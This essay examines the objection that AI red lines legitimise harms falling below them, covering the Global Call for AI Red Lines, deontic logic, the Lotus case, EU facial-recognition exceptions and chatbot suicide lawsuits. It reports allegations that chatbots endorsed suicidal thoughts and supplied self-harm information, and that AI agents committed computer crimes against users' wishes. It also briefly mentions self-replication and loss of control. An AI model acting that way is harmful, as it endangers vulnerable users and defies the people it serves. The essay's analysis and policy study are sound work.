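# The objection that AI red lines legitimise the harms below them, and the replies

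## What AI red lines are and what the objection says

An AI red line is a prohibition on a specific use or behaviour of AI that its proponents judge too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea to arms control and international humanitarian law, where the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines rest on the claim that some risks are intolerable in themselves, so states should ban such weapons outright instead of managing them. Since 2024, governments, companies and campaigners have tried to apply the same approach to AI.

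One objection to red lines is that they may seem to legitimise the harms they don't cover. If governments announce that they will never tolerate AI that helps to kill thousands of people, they may seem to concede that they would tolerate AI that contributes to a single death.

### Uses, behaviours and thresholds

A use red line limits what people may do with AI. Common examples are bans on handing nuclear launch decisions to an AI system and on using AI for social scoring, which means rating citizens by their conduct. A behavioural red line limits what an AI system itself may do, whoever asks for it. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight co-authors propose red lines that include bans on a system copying itself autonomously or breaking into computers. They also say that an AI agent must not spy through someone's webcam, even to satisfy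 a legitimate request. Authorities usually punish a forbidden use after it happens, but for a forbidden behaviour they can also impose design requirements before a system goes on sale.

Red lines on behaviours and red lines on uses can overlap. The rule that an AI system must not pass itself off as human appears among the behaviours in Russell's list and among the uses in the list of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, the campaign described below. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) surveys jurisdictions that have some influence in AI but less than the United States or China. Where they prohibit anything about general-purpose AI, they mostly restrict how people use it and seldom what it can do. About half of the use-based prohibitions are in binding law.

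A threshold is the point at which a prohibition begins to apply, such as a number of deaths, a level of capability or a degree of harm. Some red lines hardly need one. For example, a government would cross a red line on nuclear launch the first time it gave an AI system authority over one. Other red lines include a quantity. One of the Global Call's examples would prohibit systems that out-persuade human experts and that someone uses to manipulate large populations at the same time, so it would not cover the manipulation of one person. That is sub-threshold harm, meaning harm of the kind the red line addresses that is too small, or takes the wrong form, to breach it.

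Companies have their own thresholds, which are softer than red lines in the strict sense because they allow exceptions when the company has adequate safeguards. At the AI summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI developers committed to set thresholds at which they would treat a severe risk as intolerable unless they had adequately mitigated it. OpenAI, for instance, commits to halting development of a model above a critical level of cyber-offence capability, but only until it has specified safeguards that meet its standard.

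A prohibition does not have to be limited to mass harm. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Red Line Challenge* notes that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission banned lawn darts, a garden game with weighted metal-tipped darts, in 1988 after just a few deaths. In AI, the people deciding where to draw red lines have mostly chosen to start from catastrophe.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The debate centres on the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025 during the United Nations General Assembly. Two civil-society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage it. More than 300 prominent figures and more than 90 organisations have signed. Fifteen of the individual signatories have won a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement by the end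 of 2026 on red lines that are operational and backed by robust enforcement.

Su Cizem, an analyst at The Future Society who earlier worked with CeSIA, described the campaign's origins in *Drawing Red Lines w/ Su Cizem*, an Into AI Safety podcast interview from after the India AI summit of February 2026. She and her colleagues had been disappointed by the previous summit, in Paris, where they felt safety had slipped off the agenda. They first circulated a statement calling for the summits to return to safety. Then they wondered whether to ask for something bigger, and after a couple of months of discussion they settled on red lines.

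The campaign endorses no specific red line. Its organisers offer examples and leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. No treaty text exists that could be criticised for leaving out a death linked to a chatbot, so the objection has to be to the red-line format itself or to the lines that negotiators seem likely to produce.

On that last point there is some evidence. The organisers held six workshops in five countries and reported that the same six subjects came up at each:

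- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI systems
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

Most of these are very large-scale dangers, and scale is central to the organisers' case. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) opens by calling some AI applications globally unacceptable because they pose "large-scale, irreversible societal harms". Smaller harms also appear in the argument for red lines, often as warning signs. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, includes scams and children's dependency on human-like AI agents among its examples of why red lines are urgent, but describes the danger to be averted as such harms becoming widespread and irreversible. A suspicious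 reader could conclude that the individual cases matter mainly as evidence of something worse.

By late 2026 the campaign had gained considerable political support but no agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, reported on 7 September that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had called for agreed international red lines. Later that month more than 27 heads of state and government signed a statement that AI should remain under human control. The campaign's organisers welcomed it in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), but they were still urging governments to open negotiations on thresholds. They had narrowed their own focus to one threshold, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves.

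On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That period ends well after the Call's deadline. On 24 November, he told the Security Council that effective cooperation meant agreeing on common baselines for the most advanced systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

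### The objection in the words of those who raise it

The clearest statement of the objection comes from the Cizem interview. Jacob Haimes, the podcast's host, said that "having a red line almost implicitly accepts everything" that falls short of it. He presented this as his own concern and attributed it to his sceptical and untrusting temperament. For example, someone might infer that cases in which a person uses AI and comes to self-harm are okay "because there isn't a red line there". Haimes immediately said that he did not believe this himself, but he was bothered by the signal, which he thought might do harm even if nobody intended it.

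Cizem answered that she had expected to hear the question far more often since the work became public, which suggests that few people press the objection publicly. She called it one of the more philosophical problems with red lines and said that if you give people something to point to, "maybe you're excusing in some way" whatever comes before it. Neither speaker on Into AI Safety opposes red lines. The host voices the worry but rejects the inference about self-harm, and Cizem, a campaigner, restates the objection in order to answer it.

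In December 2025, experts at the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law, discussed a red line against AI systems that encourage self-harm. Cizem recalled that when the discussion moved from naming risks to setting thresholds, it raised the question of how many people would have to be harmed before the line was crossed. She described the exercise as very difficult. The difficulty is that any threshold above one person would leave some harm below the red line.

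ARTICLE 19 (2024), a freedom-of-expression organisation that supports bans, raised a related objection in its advice to groups campaigning for red lines on facial recognition and other biometric technology. It warned that narrowly drawn demands "may imply that only certain forms of biometric technologies present risks", or that the risk arises only when certain actors use them. Bans on police use of some biometric tools had already drawn criticism for leaving out the same tools at borders. The neglected harm can be as large as the prohibited one and differ only in its form or perpetrator. The worry is therefore broader than Haimes's example suggests, because lowering a numerical threshold would not help someone whom a border guard's camera misidentifies.

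### The argument step by step

Set out in full, the objection runs as follows.

1. Whoever draws a red line singles out certain AI harms as intolerable.
2. Singling out those harms implies a judgement on the remaining ones, namely that people can tolerate them.
3. That judgement lowers the pressure on governments, companies and the public to prevent the remaining harms.
4. So drawing a red line leaves the harms below it less well guarded than they would have been without the line.

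The first premise is close to a definition, so there is little reason to dispute it. The objection depends mostly on premise 2, which is less secure, because people leave harms off a list of prohibitions for many reasons. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines describe red lines as the lowest common denominator on which states can agree. On that account, a harm may be missing simply because governments could not agree about it.

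*Drawing the Line* (2026), by the human-rights group Global Partners Digital, gives another reason for leaving a harm off a list of red lines. In the group's view, red lines separate harms that better design or oversight can reduce from harms that no safeguard can fix. A dangerous fault that engineers know how to repair would stay off the list, however many people it had hurt, because the remedy is to repair it. Excluding a harm for either reason does not mean accepting it.

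But the same article also describes red lines as separating what a technology "may be permitted to do" from what it must never do, and a reader who saw only that sentence could reasonably infer premise 2 from it. Russell and his co-authors avoid the problem by stating that they do not intend red lines to cover every undesirable behaviour. So premise 2 is a weak account of what the drafters mean, though an audience might quite plausibly understand red lines that way.

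Premise 3 is a factual claim about how people and institutions react, and reasoning alone cannot settle it. They could even react in the opposite way, if a ban on the worst cases drew attention to the milder ones. The conclusion is a comparison with a world that has no red line, so a critic has to show that the line made the harms below it worse or made people more willing to tolerate them. Showing that those harms continue is not enough, because they would have continued without the line.

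### Three claims inside the objection

The word "accepts" in Haimes's formulation can mean several things, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

The objection can mean that a ban logically or legally permits whatever it does not mention. An act is weakly permitted if no rule forbids it, and strongly permitted if a rule positively allows it. A ban's silence about an act gives only weak permission, but an exemption written into the ban gives strong permission. ARTICLE 19 gives the example of several US cities that banned facial recognition with exemptions, in some cases for criminal investigations. The organisation warns that permissive regulation can encourage and legitimise the use it allows.

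A related legal distinction is between a floor and a ceiling. Both set a minimum level of protection, but a floor allows stricter rules and a ceiling blocks them. Drafters can make clear that they intend a floor by adding a savings clause, which states that the new rule leaves other prohibitions and duties in force.

"Accepts" can also describe a change in attitudes. The claim is then that a ban has a permissive effect, meaning that it tends to make acts outside it seem more acceptable than they would have seemed without the ban. This could happen even if the law on those acts doesn't change, and whether it does happen is a question for psychologists and survey researchers.

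The objection may instead be that red lines give companies an excuse. A firm whose product has hurt someone could point out that it crossed no red line, and a manager could treat the same fact as permission to release the product. This could happen without anyone's moral views changing or a court accepting the excuse. People would only have to start asking before a release whether the product crosses a red line, instead of whether it is safe. The claim already matters because the Global Call's organisers think behavioural red lines have begun to operate in company safety frameworks.

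### How it differs from other complaints about red lines

Critics more often say that red lines are vague or that nobody could enforce them. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which AI researchers were divided over red lines for AI that carries out AI research. Even supporters saw difficulties, including a specification problem. The more precisely someone defines a threshold, for example as a score on a particular test, the less closely it matches the danger that prompted it.

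The Future Society recorded similar doubts at the Athens Roundtable. Participants thought that any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary, because the process is continuous and has already begun. Many also feared that red lines would remain symbolic without a technical way to verify that developers respect them.

These are complaints that red lines will fail to stop what they forbid. The permission objection would apply even if red lines worked completely. If negotiators agreed on a perfectly clear line and inspectors caught every breach, Haimes could still ask about the person harmed just short of it. Fixing vagueness may even worsen the problem of permission, because the usual fix is a numerical threshold, which makes clear exactly how much harm falls below the line. A vague ban on "serious" harm at least lets a bereaved family argue that their case was serious.

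Cizem gave Haimes two answers. The baseline reply is that without a red line, nothing is forbidden, so drawing one can only reduce what the rules allow. The floor reply is that using a red line to mark the worst cases does not imply approval of the rest.

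## Whether a ban implies permission in logic, language and law

Suppose governments adopt a red line against any use of AI that kills a thousand people or more. It doesn't logically follow that they permit a use that kills one.

### The missing premises

Let $h(a)$ be the harm that an act $a$ does, counted here in deaths, and let $t$ be the threshold. Write $F(a)$ for "some rule forbids $a$" and $P(a)$ for "$a$ is permitted". The red line is then, for every act $a$:

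$$h(a) \ge t \rightarrow F(a)$$

The permission that troubled Haimes is:

$$h(a) < t \rightarrow P(a)$$

The red line doesn't entail the permission, because the red line can hold while the permission fails. A country could adopt the red line with $t$ at 1,000 and keep its ordinary law of homicide. Its laws would forbid every act that kills a thousand people, so the red line would hold. They would also forbid killing one person, so the permission would fail. Inferring the permission from the red line alone is like concluding that cats are not mammals because all dogs are.

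Two more premises would close the gap. One is that no other rule forbids the smaller harm:

$$h(a) < t \rightarrow \neg F(a)$$

The other is a closing rule, which legal philosophers call a rule of closure, under which whatever no rule forbids is permitted:

$$\neg F(a) \rightarrow P(a)$$

If both hold, the permission follows. The premise that no other rule applies has to be true of the whole body of law. Where people have died it is usually false, because laws on homicide, negligence and product safety predate proposals for AI red lines. The premise is more plausible for newer harms, such as a user becoming unable to manage without a companion chatbot, and there the argument depends on the closing rule.

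### What "permitted" means

The closing rule sounds obvious, mostly because "permitted" can mean either weakly or strongly permitted. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright drew this distinction in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his 1963 book *Norm and Action*. He argued that no lawgiver can list every possible act, since new kinds of act appear as skills and institutions change. For example, nobody could get drunk before someone had discovered how to make alcohol. So there will be many acts that an authority has never considered. The authority can't accuse someone who does one of them of breaking a rule, but the act is only weakly permitted. An act is strongly permitted if the authority has considered it and decided to allow it, or has issued other norms from which the permission follows. Von Wright concluded that weak permissions "are not prescriptions or norms at all".

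*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) gives a more everyday example. One rule allows people to have cats or not to have them, and no rule mentions bobcats. Someone who brings home a bobcat has broken no rule, but can't claim that anybody approved of it.

Logicians who write legal rules for computers have made weak permission precise. Governatori (2024), in *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable*, uses this clause:

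$$\mathrm{perm}_w(X) \leftarrow \mathrm{not}\ \mathrm{obl}(\sim X)$$

Under the clause, $X$ is weakly permitted if an obligation to do the opposite cannot be derived from all the rules in force. Checking the red line alone therefore proves very little, and adding a rule elsewhere can remove the permission.

Even a complete search can fail to produce a permission, because rules sometimes conflict. Governatori's example is the Sea Watch 3, a rescue ship run by an NGO. In 2019 an Italian decree banned it from rescuing migrants in waters near the Italian coast, while maritime law required any ship close to a vessel in distress to help. Governatori proves that if nothing settles which rule takes priority, neither helping nor staying away is weakly permitted under several standard methods of drawing conclusions from such rules. So weak permission isn't simply whatever remains once the prohibitions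 are listed.

The closing rule has the same two meanings. As Verenich (2017) explains in *The Gaps in Legal Systems*, the Argentine philosophers of law Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin distinguished a weak version of the rule from a strong one. On the weak version, acts that a legal system doesn't prohibit are not prohibited in it, which is trivially true of every legal system. On the strong version, the system positively permits those acts, which is a substantive norm that only some legal systems contain.

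The legal philosopher Joseph Raz drew a stronger conclusion from the weak version. He argued that where no law applies, the closing rule takes effect purely because of what the words mean, and judges must then reject any claim that no law supports. If one person claims a service from another and no law grants a right to it, the claim fails. This would strongly support the permission objection, because a family suing over a harm below the red line, in an area that no other law covers, would automatically lose.

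Navarro (2024), in *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure*, rejects this argument for two reasons. The rule "p is not prohibited if and only if p is not prohibited" can't decide a case, because it is true whatever the law requires. And if judges have a duty to protect unregulated conduct, that duty must come from a source such as a statute or a constitution. Navarro gives Article 19 of Argentina's constitution as an example of a rule that expressly permits everything the law doesn't expressly prohibit.

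Navarro seems right, and his argument creates a problem for the objector whichever version of the closing rule they use. The weak version needs no enactment, but it shows only that no rule forbids the smaller harm, which was already one of the premises. The strong version does permit the smaller harm, but only if someone has enacted it, and adopting a red line doesn't do that.

Criminal law comes closest to having such a rule, in the principle *nullum crimen sine lege*, "no crime without a law". Von Wright pointed out that this can be read as limiting the authority's right to punish without granting the subject any freedom. On that reading, a developer whose system killed one person could not be punished for breaching a red line set at a thousand deaths, but it wouldn't follow that the developer had been allowed to kill one. Civil law gives defendants even less protection. The legal theorist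 Arend Soeteman, whom Navarro quotes, saw no reason why a civil judge should have to refuse compensation for every wrong that no law had specifically forbidden in advance. So a bereaved family's claim for damages need not fail because the death fell below a red line.

Von Wright showed that lawmakers can't block the inference by adopting an unrestricted reverse rule, that whatever isn't permitted is forbidden. If nobody has considered an act, there is no permission either to do it or to refrain from it, so the rule would forbid both and be impossible to obey. A narrower rule, which forbids doing anything without permission but leaves people free to refrain, does work. Licensing regimes, such as those for new medicines, follow this pattern. Under a licensing regime for AI, staying below a red line would give a developer little reassurance, because it would still need a licence.

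### Why listeners infer permission anyway

Haimes said that red lines "almost implicitly" accept the rest, not that they entail permission. People often communicate more than their words entail, and the philosopher H. P. Grice coined the term "implicature" for what a speaker suggests without stating it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Some athletes smoke", which suggests that not all of them do, though it would still be true if they all did. Listeners assume that a cooperative speaker gives as much information as the conversation calls for, so they infer that a speaker who knew that all athletes smoked would have said so.

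The same reasoning applies to thresholds. A rule with a lower threshold is stronger, because a rule that forbids every act that kills at least one person also forbids every act that kills at least a thousand, but the reverse doesn't hold. Someone who announces a line at a thousand has therefore chosen the weaker statement, and a listener may naturally infer that the speaker didn't want to forbid the smaller harm.

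How readily listeners infer permission from a ban depends on what they think the statement is for. If a landlord puts up a notice reading "No loud music after 11 p.m.", tenants will conclude that loud music at nine is fine, since the hour would be pointless if the landlord also objected to music at nine. But if a hospital puts up a notice reading "We will prosecute anyone who assaults our staff", hardly anyone will conclude that they may scream insults at the nurses. Visitors already know they shouldn't, and they can see that the notice is about prosecution and isn't the hospital's whole policy on behaviour.

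For deaths, a red line is more like the hospital's notice, because people already know without a treaty that a suicide is terrible. Haimes's example of a person who comes to self-harm after using AI is therefore a fairly weak case for the objection, although the public may have no settled view on whether the developer is to blame. The landlord's notice is a closer match for harms about which people have few existing rules. If governments forbid AI systems that manipulate whole populations, someone might well conclude that manipulating one customer is ordinary salesmanship.

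Even when listeners do draw an inference from a red line, it is too weak to support the objection. A speaker who puts the line at a thousand deaths suggests at most that causing one death does not cross it. That may be true, but an act can fall short of a red line and still be a crime, a breach of contract or a reason to withdraw a product. To conclude that the act is acceptable, the listener must also assume that governments express disapproval only by drawing red lines.

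Speakers can cancel an implicature. "Some athletes smoke, and in fact all of them do" sounds odd but isn't a contradiction. Russell and his co-authors cancel the permissive reading in much the same way when they state that their red lines don't cover every undesirable behaviour.

Context can also cancel such an inference. Fox (2017) discusses Grice's example of a treasure hunt in *Cancelling the Maxim of Quantity*. If a friend says that the keys are in the kitchen or the hall, you normally infer that she doesn't know which. If the organiser of a treasure hunt says that the prize is in the kitchen or the hall, you don't infer this, because you expect the organiser to hold information back. The example concerns inferences about what a speaker knows, so it doesn't show whether context cancels "not all" inferences as easily.

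As in the treasure hunt, nobody expects the final text of a treaty to list everything that each government condemns. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines describe red lines as a lowest common denominator. A listener who knows this can explain the high threshold without assuming that smaller harms are tolerated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes a more general difficulty for Grice's theory, which is that speakers often have goals other than being informative. Campaigners who want signatures or diplomats who want agreement may choose a weaker statement for that reason.

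A ban's implied permission can be cancelled only for people who notice the cancellation. A delegate who sat through the negotiations knows why the threshold is high, and so does a reader who reaches the disclaimer. Someone who sees only the headline "Governments ban AI that could kill thousands" does not know this, and could understandably but mistakenly infer that lesser harms are allowed.

### "Not prohibited" and "permitted" in international law

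An agreement on red lines between governments would be part of international law, where the closing rule has an unusually strong precedent. The precedent arose from a collision on 2 August 1926, when the French steamship Lotus struck the Turkish steamship Boz-Kourt on the high seas. The Boz-Kourt sank and eight people died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities prosecuted its officer of the watch, a Frenchman named Demons, and the Boz-Kourt's Turkish captain.

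France and Turkey agreed to submit the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. *The Case of the S.S. Lotus* (1927) records that they asked whether Turkey had acted in conflict with the principles of international law. They disagreed about which side had to identify a rule supporting its position. France argued that, without a special agreement, a state was not entitled to try a foreigner for an offence committed abroad merely because the victim was one of its nationals. Turkey replied, among other things, that no principle of international law barred the prosecution.

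The court found for Turkey. It reasoned that international law rests on the consent of independent states, so one cannot presume restrictions on their independence. Lawyers call this the Lotus principle. According to *leviathan below kosovo* (2010), a blog post on the principle's later use, its best-known wording, "everything which is not prohibited is permitted", comes from Judge Loder, who dissented from the judgment. The principle also figured openly in the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, according to the post.

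The Lotus principle is the best legal support for the permission objection. If a treaty forbids AI systems that cause mass casualties, and no other rule of international law covers smaller numbers of casualties, then under this principle each state remains free to tolerate the smaller harm. But that freedom comes from the principle, and each state already had it before the treaty was drafted.

This freedom also doesn't release a state from its other obligations. Serdy (2026) defends the Lotus judgment as correct and complains that commentators blame it for claims it doesn't contain. One such claim, which Serdy calls absurd, is that if nothing prohibits an act, a state has a positive right to do it and needn't answer for other obligations it breaches in the process. The mistake is easy to make because the act is lawful either way, and the difference appears only when the act also causes something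 that another rule forbids. For example, a government might correctly say that no red line forbade an AI system it had deployed, and still be responsible if the system violated a human rights treaty.

States can also remove the freedom by agreement. They reversed the outcome of the Lotus case this way, starting with a convention in 1952. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the state whose flag the ship flies, or the accused's own state, may now prosecute someone for a collision on the high seas.

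In 2010 the International Court of Justice, the successor to the court that decided the Lotus case, gave an opinion on whether Kosovo's declaration of independence was "in accordance with international law". The majority looked only for a rule prohibiting the declaration, found none, and concluded that it "did not violate international law". Judge Bruno Simma agreed with that answer but criticised the majority for relying on the Lotus principle to reach it.

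Simma (2010), in *Declaration of Judge Simma*, argued that the majority in the Kosovo case had treated the absence of a prohibition as a permissive rule and ignored the degrees of non-prohibition, which he said range from "tolerated" to "permissible" to "desirable". He pointed out that the court would have given the same answer if international law had clearly given Kosovo a right to declare independence, so the answer didn't show whether such a right existed. In Simma's terms, an act that the law merely tolerates is "not illegal", which doesn't necessarily make it legal. He also thought that international law can be deliberately neutral about an act without being defective.

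Von Wright had drawn up a similar scale for strong permissions. The weakest is toleration, which means the authority won't interfere but doesn't promise to stop others from interfering. The permission becomes a right if the authority also forbids others to interfere, and a claim if it orders them to help. If the only AI treaty applied from a thousand deaths upwards, a company whose chatbot contributed to one death wouldn't have even toleration, since no authority would have decided to leave it alone. It certainly would have no right against a national regulator that wanted the product off the market.

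Simma was one judge writing separately, and the majority took the other view, so his opinion doesn't show that international law has given up the *Lotus* principle. The majority found only that the declaration broke no rule, not that Kosovo was entitled to make it. A government that wanted to excuse a small AI disaster could use *Lotus* to argue that it had broken no treaty, but not that the treaty's authors approved of its conduct. A company couldn't make even the first argument, because the principle concerns the independence of states and companies are subject to national law.

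### Exceptions and the dispute over live facial recognition

So far the smaller harm has been one that the ban doesn't mention. But lawmakers often write exceptions into a ban, and *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) observes that exceptions are the typical form that strong permission takes in law. For example, a statute may forbid the use of private data and then list the cases in which someone may use it. In those cases the permission doesn't depend on any closing rule.

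The best-documented AI example is the ban on live facial recognition in the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal prohibited police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, which in practice mostly means cameras that match the faces of passers-by against a database. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* describes three exceptions. Police could use the technology to search for missing children and other potential victims of crime, to prevent threats to life or safety such as terrorist attacks, and to identify people suspected of crimes with a maximum sentence of three years or more. Civil-society groups wanted lawmakers to delete these exceptions and extend the ban to identification after the event and to users other than the police.

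For a while it looked as though they might get much of this. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban several forms of biometric mass surveillance in public. According to ARTICLE 19 (2024), negotiations between the EU institutions then weakened the safeguards considerably, and the final text has exceptions and significant loopholes.

ARTICLE 19 objects partly to which uses are exempt. These often include criminal investigations, where a false match can put someone in a cell and where worries about discrimination are already most serious. It also points out that to find one missing child in a crowd, a system has to scan everyone else's face too, and that the cameras and database have to be in place before the child goes missing. An exception that lawmakers describe as rare may therefore require a permanent surveillance system.

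Such cases have led some campaigners to decide against calling for red lines at all. ARTICLE 19 reports that these groups feared governments would respond with permissive legislation, especially where those governments had already invested in the technology. The permission objection in its most practical form is this worry that campaigners will ask for a ban and get a statute that sets out when the police may use facial recognition.

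According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's article, an indefinite ban would probably mean that police fail to prevent crimes they could otherwise have stopped, so the exceptions don't benefit only police forces. An exception also lifts only the ban it is attached to, and a police force that qualifies for one must still comply with data-protection, constitutional and human rights law. ARTICLE 19 itself notes that courts and regulators have found particular uses of AI unlawful on such grounds, and it suggests litigation where a full ban is unattainable. It also warns that litigation can backfire, because a court may decide that existing law is sufficient.

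The rights groups are right about what the exceptions mean. A police chief who relies on one is relying on a decision by the legislature, and can cite it in public and before a judge. How much that decision is worth depends, as ARTICLE 19 says of exemptions generally, on who decides whether the exception applies, how much discretion they have and what safeguards follow. Whether police forces will use facial recognition more than they would have without the Act is an empirical question that its text can't settle.

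The same groups' complaint about identification after the event, and about use by anyone other than the police, is different because the definition in the ban on live recognition doesn't cover those uses. Under that ban, they have only weak permission, and showing that lawmakers approved of them requires a further argument.

A lawyer might argue that legislators who listed certain practices must have meant to permit the others. Like the earlier inference about athletes, this argument is only as strong as the assumption that the legislators meant their list to be complete. That assumption is doubtful for AI. In *Unacceptable Risks in Human-AI Collaboration*, Neuwirth and Migliorini warned that a system combined with other technologies might fall outside the wording of all four categories of prohibited practice in the Commission's proposal, yet violate their combined spirit. If legislators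 didn't foresee a combination, they can hardly have meant to approve it.

Whether a threshold works like an omission or like an exception depends on its wording. A rule could say "Nobody may deploy an AI system that kills a thousand people or more" or "Nobody may deploy an AI system that kills people, except where it kills fewer than a thousand". Both forbid the same deployments, but under the second, a developer whose system had killed one person could point to words that allowed the deployment.

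## Which red lines would cover a death linked to a chatbot

Both rules in that example set their threshold at a thousand deaths, but a red line doesn't have to count deaths. Experts have discussed at least one red line that would cover the case that worried Haimes, in which a single person self-harms after using a chatbot. The strength of the objection therefore depends on which criterion the drafters choose.

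### The lawsuits

A wave of lawsuits over chatbots and suicide began with *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia, of Florida, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in 2024 after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at the age of 14. Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters, and Garcia blamed her son's death on his long and intimate conversations with its chatbots. The judge let most of her claims go ahead and rejected the argument that the First Amendment, the US guarantee of free speech, protects what a chatbot writes, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The parties then settled, so the case never produced a verdict on whether the chatbots caused his death. Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and began looking for a buyer, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once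 Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

Matthew and Maria Raine brought the first suit of this kind against OpenAI in August 2025, after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. In *Raine v. OpenAI* they allege that ChatGPT became his suicide coach and isolated him from the people he loved. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI replied that the death was a tragedy but that ChatGPT had not caused it. The company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it.

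At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about self-harm, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported that day that the families were still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

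Much depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a family has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so those rules don't apply. The families answer that OpenAI's design choices put emotional intimacy ahead of safety, and that these choices are defects.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. Their complaints cover suicide, dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice, and AI agents that commit computer crimes against their users' wishes.

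All these plaintiffs rely on ordinary law, such as the rules on defective products, negligence and misleading claims. They haven't needed a red line to sue over one person's death, although they may still lose.

### What the figures can show about cause

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week.

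That figure measures how often people in danger use the chatbot, whether or not it put them in danger. Some would have been planning suicide anyway, and some had probably come for help. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for a workshop held by the non-profit Partnership on AI, reports that as many as one in eight US adolescents have turned to chatbots for mental-health support. Any service that attracts people in crisis, such as a crisis line, will have talked to many who later die, even if it never harms anyone.

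Clinicians cannot say with any certainty who will die by suicide. The strongest predictor is past behaviour, such as an earlier attempt, and most AI systems have no access to that history. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who said that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years.

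Litman's numbers can illustrate why cause is so hard to establish in an individual case. Suppose that three in a hundred high-risk people would die without a chatbot, and that four in a hundred die if they use one. (These rates are invented for the example, and nobody has measured such an effect.) Write $p_0$ for the first rate and $p_1$ for the second. If the chatbot never saves anyone, the share of deaths among its users that would not otherwise have happened is

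$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} = \frac{0.04 - 0.03}{0.04} = 0.25$$

Among a million such people, the chatbot would cause 10,000 deaths. But a family with only these statistics could show just a one-in-four chance that the chatbot caused the death, and civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not. On that evidence, every family would lose, even though the chatbot had caused a quarter of the deaths.

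Families in real cases usually have more than statistics, because they may have the chat logs. The logs can be powerful evidence of what a chatbot wrote, but they are weaker evidence of what would have happened if it had written something else. In the Raine case, OpenAI also relies on the full chat history for its defence.

### What a line can turn on

Drafters can base a red line on conduct, meaning what an AI system or its user does. The rule that a system must not pass itself off as human is a conduct line, because the system crosses it the first time it deceives someone, even if no further harm follows.

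A prohibition can also depend on how badly someone is hurt. A ban on AI systems that cause death would cover a single suicide, but not the case of someone who spent a miserable year dependent on a companion chatbot and then recovered.

Some prohibitions, called scale lines, depend on how many people are harmed. Their drafters have to decide which victims to count together, as well as how many it takes to cross the line. Suicides linked to a chatbot normally happen one at a time and in different places. If a line applied from fifty deaths in a single incident, a chatbot could contribute to a hundred suicides a year indefinitely without crossing it. If the drafters instead counted every death linked to the same product, that chatbot would cross the line in about six months. For suicide, the way deaths are counted could matter more than whether the threshold is fifty or a thousand.

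Finally, a line can depend on what a system is able to do, whether or not it has done it. These capability lines can be very strict. Experts at the Athens Roundtable discussed a line under which advanced systems open to the public must not be able to generate child sexual abuse material, which would keep a system off the market before it had harmed anyone. Capability lines can also be limited to harms far more severe than everyday ones, as with the Global Call's example about releasing cyber-offensive agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure.

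Capabilities are often harder to measure than to name. For manipulation, The Future Society suggests controlled studies that compare what people can do alone, what they can do with an AI system's help and what the system can do by itself. The system crosses the red line if AI adds more than a set amount, which people would still have to agree on.

### One death against seven proposed lines

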